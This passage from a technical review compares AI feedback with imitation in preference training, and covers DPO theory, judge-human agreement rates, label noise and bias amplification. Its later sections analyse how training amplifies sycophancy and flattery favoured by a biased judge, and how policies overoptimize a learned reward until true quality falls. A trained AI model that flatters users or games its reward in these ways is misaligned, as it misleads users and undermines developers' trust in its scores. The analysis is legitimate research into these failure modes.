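$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\big(\nabla_\theta s_\theta(x,y_c) - \nabla_\theta s_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\beta\,[s_\theta(x,y_r) - s_\theta(x,y_c)]\big).$$

Because π_ref stays fixed, the gradient of s_θ is the same as the gradient of log π_θ. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the SFT model, so both s terms are zero and the weight w equals one half. Suppose that the teacher's response is always the chosen one and that the rejected one is a sample from the policy itself. The rejected term then averages to zero, because

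$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The remaining term is β/2 times the gradient of the SFT loss on the teacher's responses, so the first step of DPO moves the policy, on average, in the same direction as a step of SFT.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that this stays approximately true later in training, with an added KL penalty, if β is small and the rejected responses always come from the current policy. They tested the prediction on Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had finished supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a later version of the benchmark, was 12.7%. SFT on high-quality responses raised this to 35.8%, and DPO with the same responses as the chosen ones raised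 it to 37.6%. Imitation alone therefore achieved 23 of the 25 points that DPO gained. The equivalence is looser in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, where the rejected responses stayed fixed during training, but it still makes their result much less surprising.

Pan and colleagues also varied the chosen and rejected responses separately, after ranking five responses to each prompt with a reward model. When they always rejected the worst response, improving the chosen one from low-ranked to best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. The win rate varied less, from 33.6% to 36.5%, when they kept the best response as the chosen one and changed which response was rejected.

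This supports the idea that policies learn mainly from the better response, but it doesn't show that labels are unimportant. When a prompt has several responses, the labels determine which one the policy learns from, so a judge that often picked the second-worst response would give the policy worse examples.

### Responses that the policy never samples

To explain why feedback might lose to imitation, Sharma and colleagues simulated a *bandit*, a decision problem in which a player picks one action and receives its reward. The bandit had 100 actions, ranked by reward. A strong teacher mostly picked actions around the 80th percentile, and a weak student picked actions around the 40th.

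The SFT policy imitated 500,000 of the teacher's actions. For the RLAIF policy, the researchers sampled 500,000 pairs of the student's actions, labelled each pair using the true reward and fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model. They computed the optimal policy for that reward model with β = 0.1. The RLAIF policy did better than the original student, but the SFT policy had a higher average reward.

A simplified version with round numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that the student's choices follow a bell curve centred on action 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and that each action earns 0.01 more than the one below it. By the formula for the optimal policy,

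$$\pi^*(a) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\frac{(a-40)^2}{2 \cdot 10^2} + \frac{0.01\,a}{0.1}\Big),$$

which is a bell curve of the same width centred on action 50. Even with perfect knowledge of the rewards, the student moves only ten places, because the KL penalty holds it near its starting point. Reducing β to 0.025 would move the centre to 80, but only if the reward model were accurate that far up. Among the million actions in the 500,000 pairs, action 80 would appear about 13 times and action 90 probably not at all. The reward model would have to guess their values, and a policy under a weak penalty would exploit any guess that was too high. Sharma and colleagues give the same reason for not simply lowering β.

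In Sharma and colleagues' bandit experiment, the labels came from the true reward, so they contained no errors, but the trained policy was still worse than one that had copied a good teacher. Perfect label agreement doesn't guarantee a good policy if the responses being compared are poor. The researchers add that training on feedback could beat imitation if the student sometimes sampled actions above the teacher's usual level, because the student would learn to favor the best of those actions, while imitation also copies the teacher's weaker choices.

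The bandit models the usual pipeline better than it models their own experiment, because every preference pair in that experiment contained a teacher's response. Another of their results also suggests that a lack of good samples was not the whole problem. To find out why Llama 7B had gained so little from feedback, they swapped the preference data of two models, training Llama 7B on pairs containing Mistral 7B's responses and Mistral 7B on pairs containing Llama 7B's. The table gives the win rates.

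| Model trained | Pairs with Llama 7B responses | Pairs with Mistral 7B responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Using the other model's responses changed the win rate by 2.6 points, which is not much larger than the standard error of about 1.7 on each figure. Training the other model changed it by 23.5 points. If Llama 7B had lacked only good responses to learn from, Mistral's should have helped it more. Sharma and colleagues suggest that what the model learned before fine-tuning may limit it.

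Two features of the test exaggerate the contrast. Mistral 7B was probably ahead before any feedback, and if the pairs followed the usual scheme, GPT-3.5 wrote the other response in both datasets. Even so, anyone inferring label quality from the final win rate would reach very different conclusions from the two models.

Language models also differ from the bandit in that they can generalize from one response to another. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if that response could never appear in the data, but their proof treats each response as separate. In a neural network, the same parameters affect all responses. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started with a Llama model whose responses contained 5.9 bold section headings on average. After SFT on responses with three headings, the average was 4.4. After DPO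 on pairs in which a response with three headings beat one with two, it was 81.1, and almost every word had become a heading. The policy had learned from the labels to add headings, and it added far more than any response in the data contained. A bandit with unrelated actions rules out this kind of generalization, which can produce better responses as well as absurd ones.

### Gains without a stronger teacher

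Lee and colleagues found that AI feedback improved policies even when the judge was no larger than the policy, which counts against the strictest version of the stronger-teacher view. Geng and colleagues went further and removed the judge.

They also started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following. The chosen response always came from Qwen 2.5 3B, which averaged 57.5, and the rejected one from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The original Tülu 3 recipe instead uses GPT-4o to label responses from models with up to about 70 billion parameters.

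| Source of the responses | Source of the labels | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B | Model size | 63.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B | GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Much stronger models | GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The weak responses gave the same improvement as the strong ones. GPT-4o's labels agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and replacing one set of labels with the other hardly changed the average, although the two policies differed on AlpacaEval 2. AlpacaEval 2 is the benchmark closest to the one Sharma and colleagues used, so these results do not directly contradict theirs. A policy can improve at mathematics without becoming more appealing to an evaluator, and vice versa.

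Geng and colleagues also found that preference training (DPO) with chosen responses from the 3B model gave a larger gain than imitation (SFT) of responses from Qwen 2.5 72B. This seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues' finding, but the starting points differed. Tülu 3 8B SFT had already learned from human-written and GPT-4o responses, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, so further imitation had less to add.

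*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes the same pattern in a model trained to reason at length before answering. More SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the model worse, but preference training that paired the same texts with much poorer ones improved it. A strong teacher's responses seem to help most early in training, and preference pairs can still improve the policy after imitation stops helping. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) likewise reports that a policy needs different kinds of response pairs as training proceeds.

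How reliably the judge-free method works is in dispute. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that if one model writes every chosen response and another every rejected one, any difference in their habits predicts the label. For a feature that appears in a share p_c of the chosen responses and p_r of the rejected ones, someone who saw only that feature could guess the label with accuracy

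$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert.$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone give the right answer 75% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't help.

Curci and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2 1B SFT, on datasets with the same prompts but different responses. Responses from many models, ranked by a language-model judge, raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Responses from single pairs of models, labelled by model size, lowered it by 0.14 points on average. In another test, responses drawn from nine models without a judge did better than single pairs for three of the four policies, but still much worse than the judged data. The judge may account for the remaining gap, but the two datasets also contained responses from different sets of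 models.

The same shortcut may have been available in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, where the teacher wrote one response in every pair and the SFT model wrote the other. If GPT-4 as judge nearly always preferred GPT-4's response, the model could have raised its DPO reward by copying superficial habits of style. Better labels would not have fixed this, because the fault would have been in how the pairs were constructed.

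### How far the finding extends

Sharma and colleagues argue that replacing people with a language model in the RLHF pipeline may be a poor use of that model, but they warn against applying this argument to human feedback. Paid annotators may not put in the work needed to write a detailed answer, but they can still recognize a better one, so human labels can teach a policy things that human demonstrations don't. A language model can write detailed answers without this difficulty, and generating a response may even cost less than judging two, because the judge has to read both. In the NeurIPS conference version of their paper, Sharma and colleagues add that AI feedback could still be a cheap way to instil safe behaviour, which their tests of instruction following did not measure.

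None of the later studies repeats their design with current models as teacher and judge, so the finding that feedback adds almost nothing has been shown only for models from 2023 and early 2024. The work on Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 suggests that it doesn't hold in general, at least for policies that have already had extensive SFT. A preference stage may also fail because of training details rather than the labels. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on the Olmo 3 preference data that was at first less accurate than its SFT checkpoint. After the developers switched off a mechanism that spreads work evenly across the parts of the network, DPO improved the responses without harming reasoning.

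Studies still find that the source of the responses can matter more than the labels. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), which analyzes preference training for reasoning models, found that performance on the kind of task used in training hardly depended on whether the labels reflected correct answers.

Some current recipes keep the two sources apart. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the SFT version of this Japanese model wrote four responses to each prompt, which the open model gpt-oss-120b then scored. The developers paired responses with very different scores. Since the judge wrote none of the responses, it could influence the policy only by selecting among them. A gain from such data would be better evidence of good labels than a gain from pairs that include the judge's own writing. To find out whether labelling was the best use of the judge, developers would still need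 a comparison like the one Sharma and colleagues made, with a second policy fine-tuned on gpt-oss-120b's own answers to the same prompts.

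## The view that agreement rates understate label quality

Some good policies have been trained on labels from AI judges that often disagreed with human raters. Lee and colleagues' small judge, for example, matched the raters on only 62.7% of pairs. One explanation is that agreement rates understate the quality of AI labels. Two separate arguments support this explanation, one about the raters' mistakes and one about the judge's.

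### How much agreement noisy raters allow

Suppose that one response in each pair is really better, that a human rater picks it with probability h, and that the judge picks it with probability j. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$A = hj + (1-h)(1-j), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad 2A - 1 = (2h-1)(2j-1).$$

For two human raters, j equals h. If they agree on 75% of pairs, then (2h − 1)² = 0.5, and each is right about 85% of the time. If a judge matches one of them on 78% of pairs, then 2j − 1 = 0.56/0.71, and the judge is right about 90% of the time. On these assumptions, the judge is more accurate than the people it is checked against, and even a perfect judge would match a rater on only 85% of pairs.

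It therefore matters whether one treats disagreement as error. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects error rates from earlier work. It gives 19–37% for crowdworkers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat assistants, and 22% for Lee and colleagues' judge of summaries. The 22% is the rate at which the judge disagreed with human raters. By the calculation above, the judge's error rate would be about 10%.

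The calculation fails if the judge and the raters make the same mistakes. Suppose that on 10% of pairs they all prefer a longer but worse response, and that their other mistakes are independent. The same agreement rates of 75% and 78% then imply that a rater is right on 75% of pairs and the judge on about 80%.

The argument also fails if the two rates were measured on different pairs, and Lee and colleagues' 78% covers only pairs with a confident human label. If two people would agree on, say, 85% of those pairs, a rater would be right on 92% of them and the judge on only 83%, which would make the judge clearly worse than a person.

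Even within a single set, some pairs are harder than others. If half the pairs are obvious and raters can only guess on the other half, two raters still agree on 75% of pairs, but each is right on 75% rather than 85%. Even a perfect judge can't expect to match either rater on more than 75%.

A better check is to measure judge–human and human–human agreement on the same items. Noise in the human labels lowers both rates, so a judge that is as accurate as a person should agree with a human rater about as often as a second person would. Several recent judges meet this standard. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, the judge matched human raters on 82.6% of pass-or-fail decisions, and the raters matched one another on 79.3%, but the raters saw the evidence that the judge had cited, which may have drawn them towards its answers. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests assistants for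 undesirable behaviour, judge–human agreement was 86.7% and human–human agreement was 88.9%, from a small sample. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with people on 1,994 items and classed 27 in its top tier.

Other judges do not pass, and the task seems to matter. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used the same five judges and three human raters to score answers to cultural questions. The correlation between judges and humans was 88% of the correlation among humans on task quality, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective criteria. Rater noise can't explain shortfalls of that size, because it lowers the human–human correlation too. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.967, so rater noise can explain very little of a judge's disagreement with them.

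*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, allows a rough estimate of how much noise lowers measured agreement. A single judge's scores correlated at about 0.65 with a single rater's, and averaging three judges and three raters raised this to 0.78. The correlation was about 0.83 among judges and 0.71 among raters. The usual correction for unreliable measurement, 0.65/√(0.83 × 0.71), gives an estimate of about 0.85 for very large panels. So noise hid a good part of the agreement, but judges and raters would still differ somewhat no matter how many of each were averaged.

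### Why random errors average out

The second argument is about the judge's own mistakes. If the judge randomly reverses a fraction ε of the labels, with ε below one half, the same response stays ahead, but its lead shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its original size, by the earlier formula for random errors.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Count a label as +1 if it favours response 1 and −1 if it favours response 2. If raters prefer response 1 with probability p, the average of n labels has an expected value of (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1), and for a close pair its standard error is about 1/√n. The ratio of signal to noise is

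$$\sqrt{n}\,(1-2\varepsilon)\,|2p-1|,$$

so keeping it constant requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That is about twice as many when 15% of the labels are wrong, four times at 25%, 15 times at 37% and 100 times at 45%. A reward model rarely sees many labels for the same pair, but it can pool what it learns from similar ones.

This is encouraging for AI feedback because AI labels are cheap. At the prices Lambert gives, one human label costs as much as a hundred or more AI labels, and having that many more labels would more than make up for a judge whose labels were wrong at random 37% of the time.

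Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for a version of DPO that corrects for random flips. Their loss is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_c, y_r) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_r, y_c)}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

where the first term is the ordinary DPO loss on the label as given and the second is the loss on the reversed label. Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on clean labels. The developer has to know ε or find it by trial and error.

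Ordinary training applies no such correction. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that the resulting shrunken score gaps need not prevent improvement. If the learned reward r puts all responses in the same order as the true reward, the optimal policy for r has a higher true reward than the policy it started from. One can see why from the formula for the optimal policy, which gives

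$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_{\text{true}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_{\text{true}}] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(r_{\text{true}},\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

The covariance is positive because the two rewards rise together. Shrunken scores move the policy less for the same β, but on average they move it in the right direction.

The theorem guarantees only some improvement, and not as much as clean labels would give. It also assumes unlimited data and the same chance of error on every pair. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real raters make more mistakes when the two responses are similar.

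### Fifty raters and a known reward

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether two sources of labels must agree to produce similar policies. The policies controlled a simulated walking figure learning to stand, walk or run. Fifty people watched each pair of short clips and chose the better attempt, and the majority vote became the human label. A program, not a language model, produced the synthetic labels by looking up which clip earned more of the task's known reward, so these labels were correct by definition.

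In the first round of feedback, both sources labelled the same clips. The researchers then trained a policy on each set of labels for 20,000 steps and compared its reward with that of a policy trained directly on the true reward, whose score was set to 1.

| Task | Human and synthetic labels that matched | Reward with human labels | Reward with synthetic labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
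| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

The gap was smallest for running, where the labels matched least, and largest for walking, where they matched most. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that two sets of labels need not match closely to produce similar policies.

Three tasks are too few to establish a trend, and running was the hardest of them. Even the policy trained on the true reward may have learned little about running after 20,000 steps. If so, all three policies would score about the same regardless of the labels.

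More surprisingly, the human labels did better on all three tasks, even though the comparison used the same reward that had produced the synthetic labels. Metcalf and colleagues suggest this is because people could call a pair a tie, and often did, while the program always picked a winner. Early in training, both clips show nearly random movement, so a forced choice between them gives the reward model little information. If this explanation is right, some of the mismatches were ties, which do much less harm than reversed labels.

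Policies trained on human and synthetic labels did about equally well until the last of ten rounds of feedback, at step 190,000. Afterwards the policies trained on synthetic labels pulled ahead. Their average reward for the rest of training was 0.96 against 0.61 for standing, 0.91 against 0.80 for walking, and 0.60 against 0.53 for running. The researchers think that people had trouble guiding a policy that already came close to the target behaviour. But the raters' idea of the task may also have differed somewhat from what the programmed reward measured. The figure that learned to walk from human labels was running, since both its feet left the ground.

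Agreement among the raters was a poor guide too. It rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, just before the human-trained policies fell behind. Training only on the first-round pairs with the most agreement gave lower rewards than training on randomly chosen pairs for two of the three tasks (0.55 against 0.66, and 0.56 against 0.87) and a slightly higher reward for the third (1.08 against 1.01).

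The study shows that policies can be similar even when the labels used to train them have a low matching rate. It doesn't establish that a language model's disagreements with people are harmless, because the study's synthetic labels contained no errors by the standard used to evaluate the policies.

### When a small judge contradicts the human label

In Tao and Li's study, a 125-million-parameter judge contradicted the human label on 39.4% of pairs. In 44.3% of those cases, the large reward model they used to measure quality scored the judge's choice higher. In one pair, a user asked which vegetables are healthiest. The human rater chose a response that only asked what the user meant, while the judge chose one that named kale, broccoli and other vegetables.

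By this measure, the human raters were right in 55.7% of the disagreements and the judge in the other 44.3%. Disagreements made up 39.4% of all pairs, so the human labels were more accurate than the judge's by 0.394 × (55.7 − 44.3), or about 4.5 percentage points. This is a far smaller difference than the 60.6% agreement rate suggests.

Tao and Li also argue that the judge mostly erred on close calls. Where judge and rater agreed, the chosen response scored 2.27 points higher on average than the rejected one. Where they disagreed, the judge's choice scored 0.36 points lower. The second figure is weak evidence, because large differences in both directions would also average to a small number. Their check with GPT-4, which they asked ten times about each of 100 pairs of both kinds, is more convincing. Its most common answer made up 84% of its answers where judge and rater had agreed and 66%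 where they had disagreed, so the contested pairs seem harder to decide.

In their most informative experiment, they reversed 39.4% of the human labels at random, so that the resulting dataset agreed with the original labels as often as the judge did. The table gives the average reward-model score of policies with 1.3 billion parameters. The model scored about 2.2 before any fine-tuning.

| Labels used for training | Agreement with human labels | Score of the policy |
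|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 100% | 4.63 |
| Small judge's labels | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Human labels with random reversals | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| Only pairs where the judge contradicted the human | 0% | 4.01 |
| Only pairs with randomly reversed labels | 0% | 1.53 |

The two sets of labels with 60.6% agreement produced very different policies, so the agreement rate alone could not have predicted the result. The last two rows also count against the idea that supervised fine-tuning on any assistant-like text was enough to produce the gains. Training on randomly reversed pairs made the model worse, while training on the judge's disagreements made it much better. When Tao and Li left out supervised fine-tuning, DPO still raised the score by 1.61 points with the judge's labels and by 1.55 with human labels.

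The small judge's lead over human labels means little. Over five random splits of the data, policies trained on the small judge's labels averaged 4.81 and those trained on human labels averaged 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. Policies trained with two other judges of similar size, GPT-Neo-125M and Pythia-160M, scored 4.55 and 4.87.

The weak point is the reward model used to measure quality. Its mistakes push the share of disagreements in which the judge appears to be right towards 50%. If the reward model was right on only three quarters of these difficult pairs, the judge's true share would be 39% rather than 44.3%. The reward model may also share some of the judge's preferences, in which case it would overrate both the judge's labels and the policies trained on them.

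### What happens when researchers add errors

If random errors average out, adding them on purpose should do little damage until they become very common. Gao and colleagues tested this by treating the judgments of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct. They used it to label pairs of responses from a much smaller model, made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, and trained the smaller model on the labeled pairs with DPO. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's responses beat those of the SFT model.

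Each additional ten percentage points of label errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. With 45% of labels wrong, the policy still beat the SFT model more than half the time. With 50% wrong, the labels contained no information, and the policy did worse than the SFT model.

The calculation above helps explain the shape of this curve. Raising the error rate from 10% to 20% reduces the number of clean labels that a dataset is equivalent to by 44%, while raising it from 40% to 45% reduces that number by 75%.

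In more recent experiments with larger models, the declines were smaller. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, using both ordinary DPO and a version with a sigmoid loss, which limits how strongly any single label can affect training. They then had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained models' responses with reference responses.

| Dataset | Method | No added errors | 20% | 30% | 40% |
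|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogue pairs | DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| Anthropic's dialogue pairs | Sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 84.4% | 83.9% | 82.1% |
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| UltraFeedback | Sigmoid loss | 63.3% | 63.5% | 62.8% | 60.7% |

The importance of a five-point drop at 40% errors depends on how much preference training had added. If the SFT model already had a win rate of 75% on Anthropic's pairs, these errors removed about half the gain. The datasets also contained mistakes to begin with, so the true error rates were higher than those in the column headings.

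Other studies report larger losses. In *TLRS-DPO* (2026), reversing 20% of the labels lowered results on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.7% for ordinary DPO and by 2.9% to 5.4% for three modified methods. *CompassDPO* (2026) found that ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to reversed labels in safety training, and that every method it tested got worse as the share of reversed labels rose to 30%. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from pairs with 40% of the labels reversed. The average reward was 0.88 with DPO and 0.78 with a separate reward model, compared with 0.99 for both methods with clean labels. Their corrected version of DPO, given the true error rate, also reached 0.99.

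Averaging can also fail because a network memorizes individual labels. Nishimori and colleagues trained a small network for 100 passes over 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, in which the larger digit was labeled as better. When they reversed 10% of the labels, its accuracy with the ordinary loss fell from 89.8% to 80.8%. By the formula, the full set should still have been worth about 6,400 clean labels, so lost information is unlikely to explain the whole drop. With a loss that limits the influence of each label, accuracy fell only from 92.2% to 89.9%.

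Label errors can damage a policy without lowering accuracy on labels. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), adding errors slightly raised one DPO variant's accuracy on test labels while its policy's win rate fell.

Gao and colleagues found that random reversals and two kinds of error that fall mainly on close pairs did similar harm at the same error rate. Yet labels from Tao and Li's judge did far less harm than randomly reversed labels with the same agreement rate. This apparent conflict probably arises because the two studies counted errors against different standards. Gao and colleagues used the reward model that later evaluated the policies, so every error was real by the evaluator's standard. Tao and Li counted disagreements with human raters, whose choices were often wrong by their evaluator's standard.

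If the human labels in Tao and Li's data matched the evaluator's preferences on 75% of pairs, the judge's labels would match those preferences on about 70%, and the randomly reversed labels on only 55%. In that case, the small judge would have done well mainly because many of its disagreements with the human labels were not errors, and less because its errors were on pairs of similar quality.

Errors on close pairs are easier to remove than random errors. Gao and colleagues found that discarding pairs with small score differences improved the policies when errors fell mainly on such pairs, even though it removed more than half the data. It did not help when labels were reversed at random, which makes errors as common among clear-cut pairs as among close ones. However, they used the true reward to decide which pairs to discard, and a developer would have only an estimate of it.

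All these corrections depend on knowing what kind of error the labels contain. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels based on response length, which created a preference for shorter responses. When at least 20% of the labels were reversed, a method designed to resist noisy labels predicted preferences less accurately than ordinary DPO.

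## The view that agreement rates overstate label quality

On this view, agreement rates overstate label quality because a bias too small to affect the rates can still shape much of what the trained policy writes. Training selects for whatever a judge systematically favours, as in the earlier example of a reward model that slightly overrated compliments.

### Why favoured features become more common

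Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy π* multiplies each response's original probability by e^{r/β} and divides by Z(x). This formula, given earlier without proof, follows from rearranging the training objective. For any policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

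The term β log Z(x) is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

To see what this reweighting does to a feature such as flattery, compare the responses that have it with those that don't:

$$\frac{\text{odds of the feature after training}}{\text{odds before training}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{feature}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{no feature}\big]}.$$

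If the judge adds a bonus b to responses with the feature, and these responses are otherwise as good as the rest, the ratio is e^{b/β}. Any positive bonus makes the feature more common, and the ratio grows exponentially with 1/β.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an equivalent result and apply it to a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. They show that under light pressure, a feature spreads if responses with it score higher on average, but under heavy pressure, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose that 99% of responses with some feature score 0.2 points below responses without it, and the remaining 1% score one point above them. With β at 1, training makes the feature slightly rarer. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the feature by about 220, although a developer who compared only average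 scores would expect it to become rarer.

Shapira and colleagues also point out that a feature can spread only a little if the original model almost never shows it. This limit weakens under heavy optimization pressure, because the multiplier on the feature's odds doesn't depend on how rare the feature was at the start. They also analyze best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N responses. The chosen response can show the feature only if at least one of the N does, so the feature's share can grow at most N-fold.

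A very small bias in the labels can have a large effect on the trained model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through a case in which unbiased raters would choose each of two responses half the time, but the collected labels favour one of them 53% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels gives that response a lead of log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12 points. With β at 0.1, this lead multiplies the odds of the model producing it rather than the other by 3.3, and with β at 0.02, by about 400. The 53% is illustrative, and the paper's subject, a possible shift in human raters' judgment under stress, is still a hypothesis. The same arithmetic applies to an AI judge.

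The agreement rate can't reveal a judge's bias on pairs that divide human raters evenly. On such pairs, any judge will match a randomly chosen rater half the time, whether it chooses at random or always picks the more flattering response. So it is only partly reassuring that a judge errs mostly on close calls. If those errors all favour the same feature, the reward model will learn to favour it too.

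### Two judges with the same agreement rate

Two policies can end up far apart even when their judges look equally good. For example, suppose that each response has a quality q and an irrelevant feature f, which are independent and normally distributed among the SFT model's responses, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Human raters always pick the response with the higher q.

Judge A also ranks responses by q, but 14.8% of its labels come out reversed at random, so it agrees with the raters on 85.2% of pairs. Judge B makes no random mistakes, but it ranks responses by q + 0.5f. For two randomly chosen responses, the difference in q and the difference in q + 0.5f have a correlation of 1/√1.25, or 0.894. They therefore have the same sign with probability

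$$1 - \frac{\arccos(0.894)}{\pi} = 85.2\%,$$

which gives judge B the same agreement rate as judge A.

Now suppose that the reward models learn q from judge A and q + 0.5f from judge B. This is a simplification. Random reversals would shrink the scores learned from judge A, and labels without any noise would stretch the scores learned from judge B, but a developer could offset both effects by adjusting β. For judge B, the optimal policy is

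$$\pi^*(q, f) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\frac{q^2}{2} - \frac{f^2}{2} + \frac{q + 0.5f}{\beta}\Big).$$

This describes two bell curves of the original width, centred on q = 1/β and f = 0.5/β. For judge A, the curve for q is the same and the curve for f stays at zero.

Suppose also that f does harm only when it is above 3. Only 0.13% of the SFT model's responses have an f that high. If the raters had noticed and marked down all of them, their choices could have changed on at most 0.3% of pairs, or about eight pairs in a test of 3,000. The last column of the table assumes that each harmful response cancels 20 points of quality.

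| Policy | Average q | Average f | Responses with f above 3 | Average value after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0 | 0 | 0.13% | 0.0 |
| Judge A, β = 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.13% | 2.0 |
| Judge A, β = 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 0.13% | 4.0 |
| Judge B, β = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.9 |
| Judge B, β = 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| Judge B, β = 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 16% | 0.8 |

Judge B's policy is still much better than the SFT model by the raters' standard. Its average quality rises as much as that of judge A's policy at the same β, and evaluators who looked only at q would prefer each policy equally often. Training can therefore help despite a systematic error in the labels, and head-to-head comparisons may not reveal the error.

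The damage from the error depends on what f is like at extreme values. If f is a slightly formal tone, a policy with an average f of 2 may bother nobody, and judge B is in practice as good as judge A. If f is confidence in medical advice, the same average makes a rare problem common. Under the assumed penalty for harm, the value of judge B's policy rises and then falls, even though the judge is unchanged.

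Some of these amounts of pressure are more realistic than others. With β at 0.5, judge B's policy is 2.5 nats from the SFT model (nats are the units of KL divergence under natural logarithms), about the same distance as picking the best of 32 responses. With β at 0.25, the distance is 10 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 60,000.

### Overoptimization with error-free labels

True quality can also fall when the labels contain no errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It scored pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labelled as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. The labels therefore agreed perfectly with the standard the researchers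 used to judge the results. They then trained a policy against each small reward model and tracked how the large model scored the policy's responses.

That "gold" score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

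The coefficient a measures the initial gain, and b measures how quickly that gain shrinks. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n sampling and at d = e^{a/b − 1} for reinforcement learning. Under the reinforcement learning formula, a policy trained to e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak, has lost all of its gain. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to results with n up to 1,000 and confirmed that it predicted results with n up to 60,000.

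Gao, Schulman and Hilton use a small calculation to show that random noise alone can't produce a decline. If the learned reward is the true reward X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z, both with mean zero, then a response with learned reward s has an expected true reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

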